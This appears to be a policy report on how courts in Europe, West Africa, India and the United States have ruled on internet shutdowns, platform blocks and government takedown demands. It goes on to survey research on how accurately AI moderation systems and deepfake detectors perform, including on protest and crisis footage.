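The European Court of Human Rights has dealt mainly with people whose websites were blocked because of someone else's content. Ahmet Yıldırım, a doctoral student in Turkey, kept his academic work on Google Sites, which hosts many separate websites. In June 2009 a criminal court ordered a block on a different site there, which prosecutors said insulted the memory of Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic. The telecom authority said it could block that site only by blocking all of Google Sites, and the court agreed. Yıldırım lost access to his own pages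 and still could not reach them in 2012, a year after prosecutors had dropped the original case.

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a restriction on expression only if it has a clear basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim, and is shown to be necessary in a democratic society. In *Yıldırım v. Turkey*, decided in December 2012, the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because the block failed the first requirement. Turkish law did not allow such a wide block and gave people like Yıldırım no effective safeguard against one. The Turkish courts had also not considered whether a narrower measure was possible or how much lawful material the measure would block. Turkey had to pay Yıldırım €7,500 in damages.

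Vladimir Kharitonov had a similar problem in Russia, where his website about electronic publishing shared an IP address with many others. In December 2012 the authorities blocked the address because one of the other sites carried folk tales about cannabis. In *Kharitonov v. Russia* (June 2020), the European Court of Human Rights again found that the law gave the authorities too much discretion and the owners of lawful sites too little protection. Officials did not have to check whether other sites used an address before blocking it, or to notify the owners. The court noted that millions of lawful sites in Russia remained blocked because they shared an address with a blocked site, and it awarded Kharitonov €10,000.

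Turkey and Russia both kept blocking services. In February 2014 Turkey's parliament changed the internet law to allow blocks on individual pages and to let the telecom authority act before a judge had approved. A month later the authority blocked all of Twitter and then YouTube. By the end of 2020, Turkey's Freedom of Expression Association had counted about 467,000 blocked websites and 150,000 blocked URLs. Russia blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter soon after invading Ukraine in 2022 and then left the Convention system.

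Turkey is the more useful case for predicting what elected governments do, because Freedom House classed it as an electoral democracy when a Turkish court ordered the Google Sites block. It has since lost that status. The case also shows that restrictions can come from judges. A Brazilian judge ordered the block on X in 2024, and Nepal's government cited its Supreme Court when it banned 26 services.

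### The Togo shutdown

Togo's government cut mobile internet in September 2017 during large protests against President Faure Gnassingbé. Amnesty International's Togo office, several other organisations and a journalist sued in the court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), which can hear human-rights complaints against member countries. The government argued that the protests threatened national security and could have led to civil war.

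In June 2020 the ECOWAS Court held that internet access is tied closely enough to free expression to need legal protection. It accepted that national security can justify a restriction, but only if a law provides for it. Togo had not identified such a law, so the court did not need to decide whether the shutdown was proportionate. It awarded each applicant two million CFA francs, about €3,000, and ordered Togo to prevent another shutdown and to pass laws that meet international standards.

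The order to prevent a recurrence failed. The 2017 cut lasted only days, but the blocks and throttling that the Togolese authorities imposed during the 2025 protests went on for months. Togo is a clear example of a government that lost a case, paid a small sum and restricted internet access again, but it is a weak guide to France or India, where courts and elections constrain the government much more.

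### How long rulings take and what they change

| Case | Why the government lost | Order to judgment | Remedy | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anuradha Bhasin (India) | Suspensions must be published, temporary and proportionate | 5 months | Officials had to review and publish their orders | Whitelist, then slow internet for a year; many states did not publish |
| TikTok in New Caledonia (France) | Total block with no time limit and no search for alternatives | 10½ months | Annulment | No known repeat |
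| Yıldırım (Turkey) | Law did not permit so wide a block; no safeguards | 3½ years | €7,500 | Blocks on single pages as well as whole platforms |
| Kharitonov (Russia) | Law gave too much discretion; no safeguards | 7½ years | €10,000 | More platform blocks |
| Togo | No law authorised the shutdown | 2 years 9 months | About €3,000 per applicant | Longer, more selective restrictions |

The international cases took much longer than the national ones, partly because applicants to the European Court must first go through their own country's courts. Only the Indian court ruled while a general shutdown was still in force, and it chose not to end the shutdown. The damages are trivial compared with the value a frightened government places on a week without unrest.

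These five cases are not a fair sample of shutdown litigation. They are well known because they established principles, which takes time, while quick interim orders like the one in Assam attract much less attention. They also exclude cases where governments considered a shutdown and dropped it on their lawyers' advice. A strong legal check would lead to many such decisions and few judgments, so the litigation record probably makes courts in countries such as the United Kingdom look weaker than they are.

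The evidence is limited, but the cases suggest that governments adopt the procedures judges require more readily than they give up the power to order shutdowns. India now limits how long each order can last and requires officials to publish it, yet they still cut the internet dozens of times a year. If this pattern carries over, democracies that lose court cases about AI content controls will probably keep the controls but add notices, review committees and expiry dates.

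### Whether rulings push governments towards filters

Some opponents of shutdowns worry that winning in court will lead to a different kind of censorship. When a court applying a proportionality test rules that a shutdown was not the least restrictive option, the government learns that it needs a milder measure, and software that removes particular posts is an obvious candidate. The Indian judges added to the pressure for milder measures when they refused to accept a lack of technology as an excuse.

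Kashmir is the best example of a ruling that influenced a government in this way. The government introduced the whitelist within days of the judgment, and it resembled what the judges had suggested. But allowing access to only 301 websites is still close to a shutdown, and the government could do it with a list and a firewall, without AI.

Turkey's 2014 amendment also followed a ruling, and by allowing blocks on single pages, it directly addressed the problem in Yıldırım's case. But leaked recordings that implicated ministers in corruption could also explain the timing. They were spreading on Twitter and YouTube that winter, and the government wanted them gone quickly. The government also kept using wide blocks after the amendment, blocking both platforms a few weeks later.

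The ruling in Kharitonov's favour cannot have prompted the Russian law that required operators to install equipment for selective blocking, because that law took effect in November 2019, seven months before the ruling. The authorities already had a practical reason to block more precisely, since their attempt to block the messaging app Telegram in 2018 had knocked out millions of unrelated IP addresses and disrupted ordinary businesses. In the Togo case, the judges faulted the lack of a law authorising the shutdown, so the government could comply by passing one, however broad the shutdowns it allowed.

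The French ruling goes furthest in this direction because its third condition allows a block only until the government has a narrower measure in place. In the next serious riot, a French prime minister who wanted to be safe in court would first ask TikTok to remove posts, switch off certain functions or change what it recommends. These steps could satisfy the judges without any AI if TikTok used human moderators, but it would probably use software for much of the work.

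Encryption adds to this pressure. Most websites now encrypt their traffic, so a telecom operator can generally see which site a person visits but not which page. An operator told to block one article or video therefore has to block the whole site. For this reason, Turkey's 2017 order over a few Wikipedia articles made the entire encyclopedia unavailable for almost three years, until the Constitutional Court ruled against the block. Often only the platform can carry out the narrow measures that judges prefer. Rulings against wide blocks can therefore lead governments to direct their demands at platforms instead of telecom operators, and short deadlines and large volumes then encourage platforms to automate.

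The steering argument plausibly explains where governments turn after losing in court, but it does not support the substitution hypothesis. Turkey kept its older powers when it added the narrower ones. In Delhi, six years after the Anuradha Bhasin ruling, the central government asked platforms to act on protest posts and then imposed a shutdown anyway. A ruling that forbade shutdowns altogether might produce substitution, but none of these judges issued one.

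The argument also depends on judges treating a filter more leniently than a blackout. That is likely in an emergency. The French interim judge found no urgency when one app was blocked and others stayed available, and a user who has lost a single post would find urgency even harder to prove. Over a longer period, challengers could do better, because a legal duty to run automated moderation may last for years. A case that takes ten months could then be decided while the duty is still in force, which was impossible for the two-week block on TikTok.

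People have to notice a restriction before they can challenge it in court. Bhasin could not publish her newspaper, and Yıldırım and Kharitonov could see that their websites were inaccessible. A person may never find out that a platform has ranked their post lower, and would struggle to prove in court that a government request was the cause. Legal challenges are therefore likely to focus on published filtering laws and on removals that come with a notice, and to miss most informal requests about ranking.

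## Court rulings on automated filtering and takedown systems

The fullest judgment on state-mandated filtering comes from a copyright dispute. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes platforms such as YouTube liable when users upload songs or films without permission. A platform can avoid liability by trying its best to get a licence, acting quickly when a copyright owner reports an infringement, and trying its best to keep out works that owners have identified. In May 2019 Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) to annul the duty to keep works out, arguing that platforms could meet it only with software that checks every upload.

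### Poland v. Parliament and Council

In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the CJEU ruled that the liability rule in Article 17 of the EU's copyright directive in effect required platforms to filter content, although the article never mentions filters. The European Parliament and the Council, which had passed the directive, argued that Article 17 did not limit users' freedom of expression and that they were not responsible for any limit. The judges rejected both arguments. At the hearing, neither institution had been able to name an alternative to automated tools. The same reasoning would cover India's three-hour deadline, which also encourages automation without explicitly requiring it, though Indian courts do not have to follow CJEU rulings.

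The judges then applied a proportionality test. Poland had proposed a milder rule, under which platforms would seek licences and remove what copyright owners reported but would not have to prevent uploads. The judges agreed that this would restrict speech less but found it would protect copyright less effectively, so filtering passed the necessity step. They also held that a restriction needs stronger safeguards when it is automated and, citing the Yıldırım case, that blocking something before publication requires a particularly tight legal framework.

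The judges upheld Article 17 because they found sufficient safeguards for freedom of expression in the directive. Under their central condition, a filter that "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content" is incompatible with that freedom. The directive forbids platforms to block lawful uploads, including quotation, criticism and parody. Platforms also cannot be required to block material if they would have to assess independently whether it is unlawful. A user whose upload is blocked or removed can complain, and a person must review the complaint without undue delay. If that fails, the user can go to an impartial dispute body or a court.

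The ruling sets no acceptable error rate. The judges assessed the directive as written, without examining any working filter, and left national laws and the platforms' own measures to later cases. Poland had also argued that a wrongly blocked post might no longer interest anyone by the time it was restored. A right to complain only partly solves this problem, especially for news footage.

Quintais (2022), in *Between Filters and Fundamental Rights*, suggests the ruling could affect content moderation across EU law. If courts extend it to political content, the ban on independent assessment would matter most, because software can compare uploads with a film supplied by its copyright owner, but nobody can supply a comparable file for every false statement about a riot. In 2019 the CJEU allowed national courts to order Facebook to remove copies of a post that a court had found defamatory, along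 with posts that repeated its message in nearly the same words. Under that approach, the software only looks for repetitions of what a judge has already found unlawful.

In June 2020, France's Constitutional Council struck down a law that gave platforms one hour to remove terrorist content after a police notice and 24 hours to remove obviously illegal hate speech after a user's report. It objected that an hour left no time to get a judge's ruling and that the penalties encouraged platforms to remove lawful posts. Two years later, it upheld a law that applied the EU's one-hour rule and required judges to rule on challenges within 72 hours. Both laws set the same deadline for removing terrorist content, so the safeguards largely explain the different outcomes.

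### X's challenge to Sahyog

India's main case concerns Sahyog, the portal through which officials send takedown notices. X asked the Karnataka High Court to declare that section 79(3)(b) gives officials no power to order removals. It argued that they must use section 69A, which India's Supreme Court upheld in *Shreya Singhal* (2015) because of its procedural safeguards. The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal* lists these safeguards as written reasons, notice to the affected party and review by a committee. X called the portal a parallel mechanism that avoided all of them.

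Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed the petition on 24 September 2025 in a 351-page judgment, calling the portal "an instrument of public good". Anand, Bhatnagar and Dubey explain in *Due Diligence over Due Process?* that he treated the rule behind the notices as a valid duty of care for platforms that want to keep their safe harbour, and found it neither vague nor arbitrary. The CJEU had also examined a liability rule, but it considered what platforms would have to do in practice.

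According to The South First, Nagaprasanna also held that X could not rely on Article 19 of the constitution, because it protects the free speech of Indian citizens only. This makes it harder for X to defend its users, since it receives the notices and can see how many there are but cannot claim the right they may violate. Indian users can claim that right, but Singh found that they get little information about who wants a post removed or why.

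X appealed, as did DigiPub, an association of Indian digital news publishers. The comedian Kunal Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani had separate cases in Bombay. The central government asked to move all four cases to the Supreme Court, which suspended them on 22 July 2026, according to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. Hindustan Times' *SC stays pleas in HCs against Sahyog portal* (2026) says the government wants the Supreme Court to rule on whether section 79(3)(b) is constitutional.

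The order, which came two days after the march on Parliament in Delhi, suspended the lawsuits but left the portal running. Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die* reports that the Bombay High Court adjourned its two cases indefinitely on 11 September because of the order. Neither the Karnataka nor the Bombay court could therefore rule on the portal during October's removals. A single national ruling would be useful, since high courts in different states could disagree, but no Supreme Court decision appears to have followed by early December, more than two years after the portal opened.

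Courts can also expand the use of such systems, as the Gujarat High Court did when it told platforms to join Sahyog. LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026) reports that X asked the court on 14 August to change that instruction.

### The government's fact-checking unit

The Indian government lost a case over 2023 rules that let it set up a unit to flag "fake, false or misleading" content about government business. A platform that kept flagged posts up would risk losing its safe harbour. Kamra and several media associations sued. The two Bombay High Court judges who heard the case disagreed with each other in January 2024, so a third, Justice A. S. Chandurkar, decided it.

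The government formally named the unit on 20 March without waiting for his opinion, but the Supreme Court of India (2024) suspended the notification the next day, four weeks before a national election began. No other court in these cases acted so fast. The petitioners could move quickly because the government had to publish its notification before the unit could use the power, which gave them a dated document to challenge without having to find a wrongly removed post.

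Chandurkar sided with the petitioners on 20 September 2024. NDTV reports that he found the phrase "fake, false and misleading" too vague and the rules contrary to the constitutional rights to equality, free speech and the practice of a profession. Bar & Bench's *Five reasons why Bombay High Court struck down IT Rules Amendment* adds the objection that the rules would have made the government the final judge of false news about itself. The government had argued that citizens are entitled to accurate information. According to BOOM, the court replied that there is no separate "right to the truth" and that the state has no duty to ensure citizens receive only what its fact-checking unit considers correct. *Bombay High Court Strikes Down the Controversial IT Amendment Rules* (Khatoon, 2024) dates the formal decision to 26 September. The unit still publishes fact-checks, but it can no longer put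 a platform's safe harbour at risk.

In principle, the Karnataka and Bombay decisions are compatible, because a Sahyog notice is supposed to name a law that the post breaks, whereas the unit could have flagged a legal post for being misleading. In practice the difference is smaller, because no independent person checks the legal claim before a notice goes out. An official who wants a "false" post removed can cite a public order law instead.

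### The Supreme Court's orders of August 2026

India's Supreme Court made two relevant orders in August 2026, neither of which settled the legal questions. On 17 August it told Meta to restore the Facebook and Instagram pages of the Gujarat branch of the Aam Aadmi Party, an opposition party, on condition that objectionable posts were removed (Bakshi, 2026, *Supreme Court Directs Meta To Restore AAP Gujarat's Facebook, Instagram Pages*). Like the rulings on shutdowns, this order replaced a broad restriction with a narrower one. The condition is not in itself a finding that the posts were illegal, so the order gives other users little guidance about what they may publish. A political party also notices at once when its page disappears and, unlike most users, has lawyers to complain about it.

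The order of 11 August concerned a request for more blocking. The petitioner, Narendra Kumar Goswami, wanted an urgent procedure for blocking access in India to specific links containing threats, private details or illegal AI-generated content. The judges told the government to consider the request, according to *Supreme Court Directs Union To Consider Plea Seeking Mechanism* (Jain, 2026). They did not order the government to create the procedure, so the case is not evidence that the court has demanded AI filtering.

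### Murthy v. Missouri and informal pressure

In the United States, the First Amendment would make it very hard for the government to order platforms to remove lawful political speech, so the main disputes have been about informal pressure. Two states and five social media users sued the Biden administration, alleging that officials had pressured platforms into suppressing posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. A federal judge in Louisiana barred many officials from such contacts with platforms, and an appeals court upheld a narrower version of his order.

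The US Supreme Court reversed the lower court's ruling by six votes to three on 26 June 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri*. The majority held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. To get an order against future pressure, at least one plaintiff had to show a substantial risk that officials would cause an injury the order would prevent. The court did not decide whether the officials had acted unlawfully.

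This is difficult to prove because the platform stands between the official and the user. DiResta (2026) explains in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish* that platforms had their own reasons to moderate Covid posts and often used their own judgment. The strongest plaintiff, Jill Hines, could barely connect her past restrictions to officials and could not show that more were likely. The majority had good reason to be cautious, because officials need to be able to tell a platform about a foreign influence campaign or a false evacuation notice, and blaming them for every later removal would discourage this. But the same rule protects an official who threatens a company in private if the company then cites its own policies.

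In a later case, Hines and another *Murthy* plaintiff, Jim Hoft, sued researchers who reported misleading posts to platforms. Masnick reports in *Facebook stories* that the Louisiana judge who had ruled for them in *Murthy* dismissed this suit in 2026. Facebook's notice to Hines gave the company's own policy as the reason, and the judge treated this as evidence that Facebook had acted independently. The dismissal was probably right, since the researchers were not officials and had apparently never reported her post. But a court would also infer that the platform had acted independently if a user received the same notice after a phone call from a ministry.

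The *Murthy* case ended in a settlement in March 2026, after the Trump administration had taken the plaintiffs' side. The *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana bars three federal agencies from threatening five platforms with punishment to make them suppress posts. Unlike most legal texts, it expressly covers suppression through changes to algorithms. But it protects only the plaintiffs' own posts, and they must give an agency at least 15 business days to correct a violation before returning to court, so it would be useless against pressure that lasts three days. It contains no admission of wrongdoing by officials.

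Plaintiffs have done better when officials publicly took credit for takedowns. Kassandra Rosado ran a Facebook group where people in the Chicago area reported sightings of immigration agents, and Kreisau Group made an app for storing videos of the agents' activity. In October 2025, Facebook disabled the group and Apple removed the app. That month, Attorney General Pam Bondi said of some similar apps, "we had Apple and Google take down the ICEBlock apps." According to Reason (2026), Apple told Kreisau that it had acted on information from law enforcement.

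Rosado and Kreisau sued in February 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi*, a federal judge in Illinois ruled for them on 17 April, finding that officials had probably violated the First Amendment by demanding the removals and hinting at prosecution. The injunction bars the officials from using "formal or informal" means to pressure Facebook over the group. In August the judge refused to dismiss the case, which continues.

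The court ruled quickly, nine weeks after the lawsuit was filed, but this was six months after the removals. The ruling also binds only the officials, so Facebook could lawfully have kept the group closed. The plaintiffs could rely on public statements and a revealing message from Apple, evidence they would not have had against a more discreet government.

### A three-day order to filter false content

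Suppose riots break out in a large city and the interior ministry tells every large platform in writing to filter "false content about the protests" for three days. The platforms use classifiers to comply. A court can judge this order by the same four steps as the earlier example of a one-day blackout in a city of a million people.

Many courts would first examine the law behind it. Turkey, Russia and Togo all lost their cases on this point. The ministry would need a statute that lets it restrict false statements, and most democracies do not outlaw statements merely for being false. The wording is also a problem because it resembles the phrase that the Bombay court found too vague. It covers an invented massacre, an exaggerated crowd estimate and an honest mistake about which road is closed. It would also cover a true report of a police shooting for as long as the police denied it.

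If the order passes this test, the judges consider its objective. Preventing violence is important enough, as it was for the blackout. But "false content" is a much wider category than content likely to cause violence, and includes statements that merely embarrass the ministry.

The filter has a stronger rational connection to its aim than the blackout, because it can remove a dangerous rumour from public platforms while leaving people able to call an ambulance or read a correction. It may also delete corrections that repeat the rumour, but it would probably still pass this step.

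Next, the judges ask about less intrusive measures, such as publishing corrections, asking for labels, or sending notices about particular posts. The ministry would answer that notices are too slow, and the CJEU accepted a similar argument about copyright. The ministry would have more trouble explaining why it did not limit the order to false claims that call for or are likely to provoke violence, since a narrower order would be easier to apply and would serve the stated purpose equally well.

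The last step is the balance of harms, where the filter's main advantage is that it affects fewer people. Suppose people publish 500,000 posts about the protests in the three days, and the filter wrongly removes 2 percent of them. That is 10,000 posts by at most 10,000 people, while the blackout disconnected a million. The error rate is invented. Real rates vary widely with the type of content and might well be higher during a riot, when the events are new.

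Counting authors understates the harm because each removed video may have had thousands of potential viewers. The errors would also all concern the protests, the subject on which the public most needs independent information. A filter that relies on official statements to decide what is false would remove more content from the government's critics than from its supporters, whereas a blackout silences both.

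The judges may also not know the filter's error rate. Everyone in the city can describe what the blackout did to them, but only the platforms know what the filter removed, and even they don't know which removals were mistakes until somebody checks. The ministry could submit an affidavit listing the dangerous rumours it had stopped, but nobody could submit a matching list of the accurate reports that were blocked. A proportionality test based on this evidence would favour the filter for reasons unrelated to its real effects.

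The order might never reach a court, because the thousands of people who might have grounds to sue would not know they did. The ministry sent a letter and published nothing, and an author whose post disappears may get a notice citing only the platform's own rules on misinformation.

### Safeguards and their use during unrest

Courts have already asked for most of the safeguards that this order lacks, though in different cases and for different kinds of restriction.

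| Safeguard | Where a court required it or relied on it | What it would change here |
|---|---|---|
| Clear definition of the banned content | Bombay ruling; *Poland* | The ministry would have to name the claims or the kind of danger |
| Published order | *Anuradha Bhasin* | Rights groups could sue at once |
| Notice with reasons | *Shreya Singhal* | Authors would know that the state was involved |
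| Complaint reviewed by a person | *Poland* | Authors could get posts back, perhaps within the three days |
| Access to a court | *Poland*; French ruling of 2020 | Little, unless judges can rule within hours |
| End date and regular review | *Anuradha Bhasin*; New Caledonia ruling | The ministry could not keep renewing the order unexamined |

The requirement of an end date comes from the cases on shutdowns and platform blocks. The CJEU did not require an end date in *Poland*, because copyright infringement is a permanent problem and the duty to filter is meant to last. A government could avoid an end date in the same way by presenting a filter meant for riots as ordinary platform regulation.

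Publication may be the most valuable of these safeguards, because it lets someone sue without first finding a removed post. The fact-checking case began that way. Poland did not need an injured user either, because EU governments can challenge EU laws directly. The French Constitutional Council reviewed the 2020 law before it took effect. These procedures avoid the problem of standing, but they require a written law or rule, so they cannot be used to challenge a demand made by telephone.

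No court appears to have tested this set of safeguards on an automated filter during unrest. The CJEU's judgment concerned music and films in normal times, and the judges in Bombay stopped a unit before it had used its power. India came closest to a test in 2026, when an "automated system" was removing users' protest posts during a political crisis. But the main cases were suspended by then, and the Supreme Court's directions of 11 October dealt with internet access, movement and detention, not the removals. It is therefore unknown whether human review would work when a riot produces thousands of complaints in a day, or whether any judge would order a platform to switch off a filter while unrest continued.

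## Tests of how accurately AI moderates and detects content

No single tool does everything a government facing a riot would want: find dangerous posts within minutes, in every language people are using, and leave honest reports of the same events alone.

### How the tools work

Hash matching, the fingerprint comparison in Ofcom's codes, comes in two forms. A cryptographic hash changes completely when one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash records coarse features such as the pattern of light and dark, and software treats two images as the same if their hashes differ in only a few places. This method can usually match compressed or resized copies.

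Developers train a classifier on thousands of posts that people have labelled. They adjust the model until its scores match the labels, and it can then score posts that nobody has reviewed.

A language model can moderate from a written policy instead. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which software combines an instruction, the policy and the post into one prompt, the model estimates the probability that the post breaks the policy, and a threshold turns that estimate into a decision. Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, describe gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model with published weights that works this way and outputs explanations of its decisions. They argue that a written policy alone cannot fully control what such a model does. The approach is appealing in a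 crisis because an official can rewrite a policy in minutes, while a classifier needs new labelled examples for each new kind of offence.

Most synthetic-media detectors are classifiers, trained on real and generated media, that respond to statistical traces left by generators. Watermarks and provenance records are available only if whoever makes the file includes them. A watermark is a faint pattern that a generator adds to an image or sound and that matching software can find later. A provenance record is signed data, attached to the file, about which camera or program made it and how people edited it. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) point out in *CivicBench* that commercial video services mark their output, but the eight open generators they used do not.

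| Tool | What it can recognise | What defeats it in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | Copies of listed items | Heavy cropping or filming a screen hides a copy; news reports that reuse an item cause false matches |
| Trained classifier | New posts that resemble its training examples | Satire, quotation, new slang, mixed languages |
| Language model with a written policy | New posts that the policy covers, including some indirect ones | Vague rules, missing context, events too recent for the model to know about |
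| Synthetic-media detector | Output of generators like those in its training data | New generators, compression, subtitles, filters |
| Watermark or provenance record | Media whose maker marked it | Unmarked generators; screenshots and re-recording, which can lose the mark |

Most genuine phone footage has no watermark or provenance record either, so a missing mark is not evidence of a fake.

### Language models as moderators

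Language models now find far more harmful posts than at least one platform's own system. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand, using the platform's categories. They gave several models Bluesky's policy and compared the models' decisions with those of Bluesky's moderation service, which combines software and human reviewers.

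The most realistic part of the test used 1,000 random posts, of which 2.7 percent were unsafe. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe posts that the system flags.

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 (open-weight) | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Bluesky's own service | 1.00 | 0.12 |

Bluesky's service flagged no safe posts but missed nearly all the unsafe ones. The best model found two-thirds of the unsafe posts, but almost half of the posts it flagged were safe. The sample contained only about 27 unsafe posts, so a few different decisions would change these figures noticeably.

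None of the models flagged any of 1,000 posts from verified organisations, including news media. This is a good sign for professional reporting, but the footage most at risk during a protest often comes from individuals. Bluesky's categories also poorly match what a ministry would want, since six of its nine main labels cover sexual material, graphic media and self-harm, and none covers false rumours.

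A large platform could afford to use such models in an emergency. Running Gemini on all 4,000 posts cost $26 to $49, depending on how much of the policy the prompt included. At those rates, checking 10 million posts would cost roughly $65,000 to $123,000.

Hate speech is closer to what governments worry about during riots, and it is harder to detect. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) sampled from all 375 million public tweets posted on one day in September 2022. Native speakers labelled 540,000 of them, three to each tweet. On average across eight languages, 0.29 percent were hateful and 0.025 percent were violent hate speech. No threshold gave any classifier both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, an older model than those in the Bluesky test, found most of the hateful tweets only when it also flagged a great many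 harmless ones.

These kinds of errors would matter in a political crisis. Among the tweets with the highest hate scores, the most common false positives were rude or aggressive but did not attack a protected group. Much angry political speech also fits this description. The classifiers also flagged people who quoted or mentioned hate speech without endorsing it, a group that includes victims and reporters. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) found that even models that were fairly good at recognizing when members of a group use slurs among themselves tended to treat this use as hateful or toxic.

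Different systems also disagree about the same sentence. The Annenberg School for Communication reports that its researchers Fasching and Lelkes ran 1.3 million artificial sentences through seven moderation systems. The systems were fairly consistent about statements on race, gender and sexual orientation, but much less so about groups defined by education, interests or class. A government that required "AI moderation" without naming a system would therefore get different censorship on different platforms.

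### Languages with little training data

Classifier performance varies even among widely spoken languages. Tonneau and colleagues measured average precision, which summarises a classifier's precision at different thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The best classifier they found for each language scored 0.31 in French, 0.11 in English, 0.08 in Arabic and 0.02 in Turkish. English has the most training data, so a shortage of data cannot be the only reason for low scores.

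Using one threshold for all languages can make the problem worse. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave AI evaluators the same material in 23 languages, and the evaluators scored it more generously in languages with less training data. Acceptance rates under a single threshold differed by up to 43 percent between languages, so harmful content is more likely to pass in languages with less training data. The usual accuracy test did not reveal this, because the evaluators still ranked pairs of answers correctly more than 90 percent of the time.

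In *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of hate-speech tests for Southeast Asia, most models performed well in Vietnamese and Indonesian, but several open models struggled with Tamil and Tagalog. Extra training on local hate speech did not reliably help, and it worsened results in Malay, Thai and Indonesian.

Poor language coverage can cause both too little moderation and too much. Research on fifteen African languages, reviewed in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), cites documented cases of both in the Global South, where some platforms left content unmoderated and others removed posts because a keyword appeared out of context. Many people mix languages in one sentence or write one language in another's script, but most safety tests contain no such text. Hindi mixed with English is common on Indian social media, so a filter that works well on standard Hindi and standard English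 could still perform badly on posts about a protest in Delhi.

### Deepfake detectors in the laboratory and online

Tests on the Deepfake-Eval-2024 dataset first made clear that deepfake detectors perform worse online than in the laboratory. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), open-source detectors lost about half their AUC on fakes that people had shared on social media in 2024, and no commercial system reached 90 percent accuracy. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested detectors on political deepfakes from social media and concluded that those developed in academia and government were not ready for direct use.

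Detectors have improved since then, mainly through better training data, but the gap remains. In *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight detectors on real and fake videos from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms. One detector's accuracy fell from 99 percent on a standard laboratory set to 69 percent on the online videos. Retraining the detectors on a newer and more varied collection generally improved their accuracy on the online videos.

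Ordinary editing explains part of the gap. Yang and colleagues added logos, subtitles, scrolling comments and stickers to laboratory videos, and every kind of overlay lowered detection accuracy. One detector's accuracy fell from 89 percent to about 50 percent on videos with subtitles. News organisations and protesters routinely add subtitles and logos without intending to hide anything. *VendorBench-100* (2026) reviews studies that found similar losses after recompression and resizing, which platforms apply to nearly every upload.

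Another part of the gap arises because detectors learn incidental patterns in their datasets. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites research attributing much of the apparent progress in detection to such shortcuts. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, found an example in Skyra, a detector that receives video frames with their timestamps. When they fixed the length of generated clips at about five seconds, the share that one version of Skyra recognised as fake rose from 34 to 96 percent. Fake clips in a related dataset often ended at exactly five seconds, so the detector had probably learned to associate that length with fakes.

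### Tests on crisis and protest footage

The study by Liang and colleagues comes closest to the conditions of a political emergency. They collected 1,830 real clips of events such as wars, disasters, political crises and threats to public safety, and gave nine video generators the first frame and a description of each clip. Some commercial services refused requests, which left 16,056 fakes. This method imitates turning a real photograph of a riot into a video of something that never happened.

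Seven conventional detectors had AUC scores of 68 to 99 percent on public datasets, but averaged between 44 and 57 percent on the crisis clips, depending on the generator. Guessing would score 50 percent. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged about 63 percent of clips correctly, with real and fake clips weighted equally. Simulated resharing reduced the share of fakes recognised by several detectors built on language models from 46 percent to 1.4 percent. A rumour that has already spread widely may therefore be the hardest to check automatically.

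Twenty human reviewers also did poorly, identifying 60 percent of the fakes and calling 23 percent of the real clips AI-generated. Only 41 percent of their judgments were correct on clips from Seedance 2.0, one of the newer commercial generators.

Only Cakiroglu and colleagues report separate results for protests. Their test set has 10,800 generated clips of invented politicians and 2,632 real political clips, including 806 of protests. They set each detector's threshold in training so that it should wrongly flag 5 percent of real clips. On the real political clips, most of the earlier detectors wrongly flagged between 10.6 and 15.1 percent, and two flagged more than a third.

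| Detector | Real protest clips wrongly flagged | Real State Department clips wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mavali and others, one version | 1.9% | 91.5% |
| Tau-Anchor (new in this study) | 4.7% | 7.2% |
| STREAM | 10.9% | 19.5% |
| Shahjahan and others | 52.9% | 22.2% |

The detector with the best result on protests flagged nearly all the clips from the US State Department. A low error rate on one kind of footage therefore doesn't guarantee a low one on another, and a government would have to test a detector on local protest videos before relying on it. Even the new detector, with its 4.7 percent error rate, would wrongly flag 4,700 of every 100,000 genuine protest videos.

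Tau-Anchor reached an AUC of 0.941 on this test, while the earlier general-purpose detectors reached at most 0.781. It found 78 percent of the fakes at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. This is real progress, but its AUC fell to 0.715 on a separate set of official statements. The results look much better than those of Liang and colleagues partly because the fakes differ. Cakiroglu and colleagues used open generators working from text alone, while the crisis test started with real images and included commercial generators.

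False alarms are more serious for protest footage than for entertainment, because officials can use them to dismiss evidence. Cakiroglu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which White House staff indicated that a video of items being thrown from the building was genuine, but President Trump then blamed AI. A wrong "AI-made" label on a video of police violence would make such a denial more believable.

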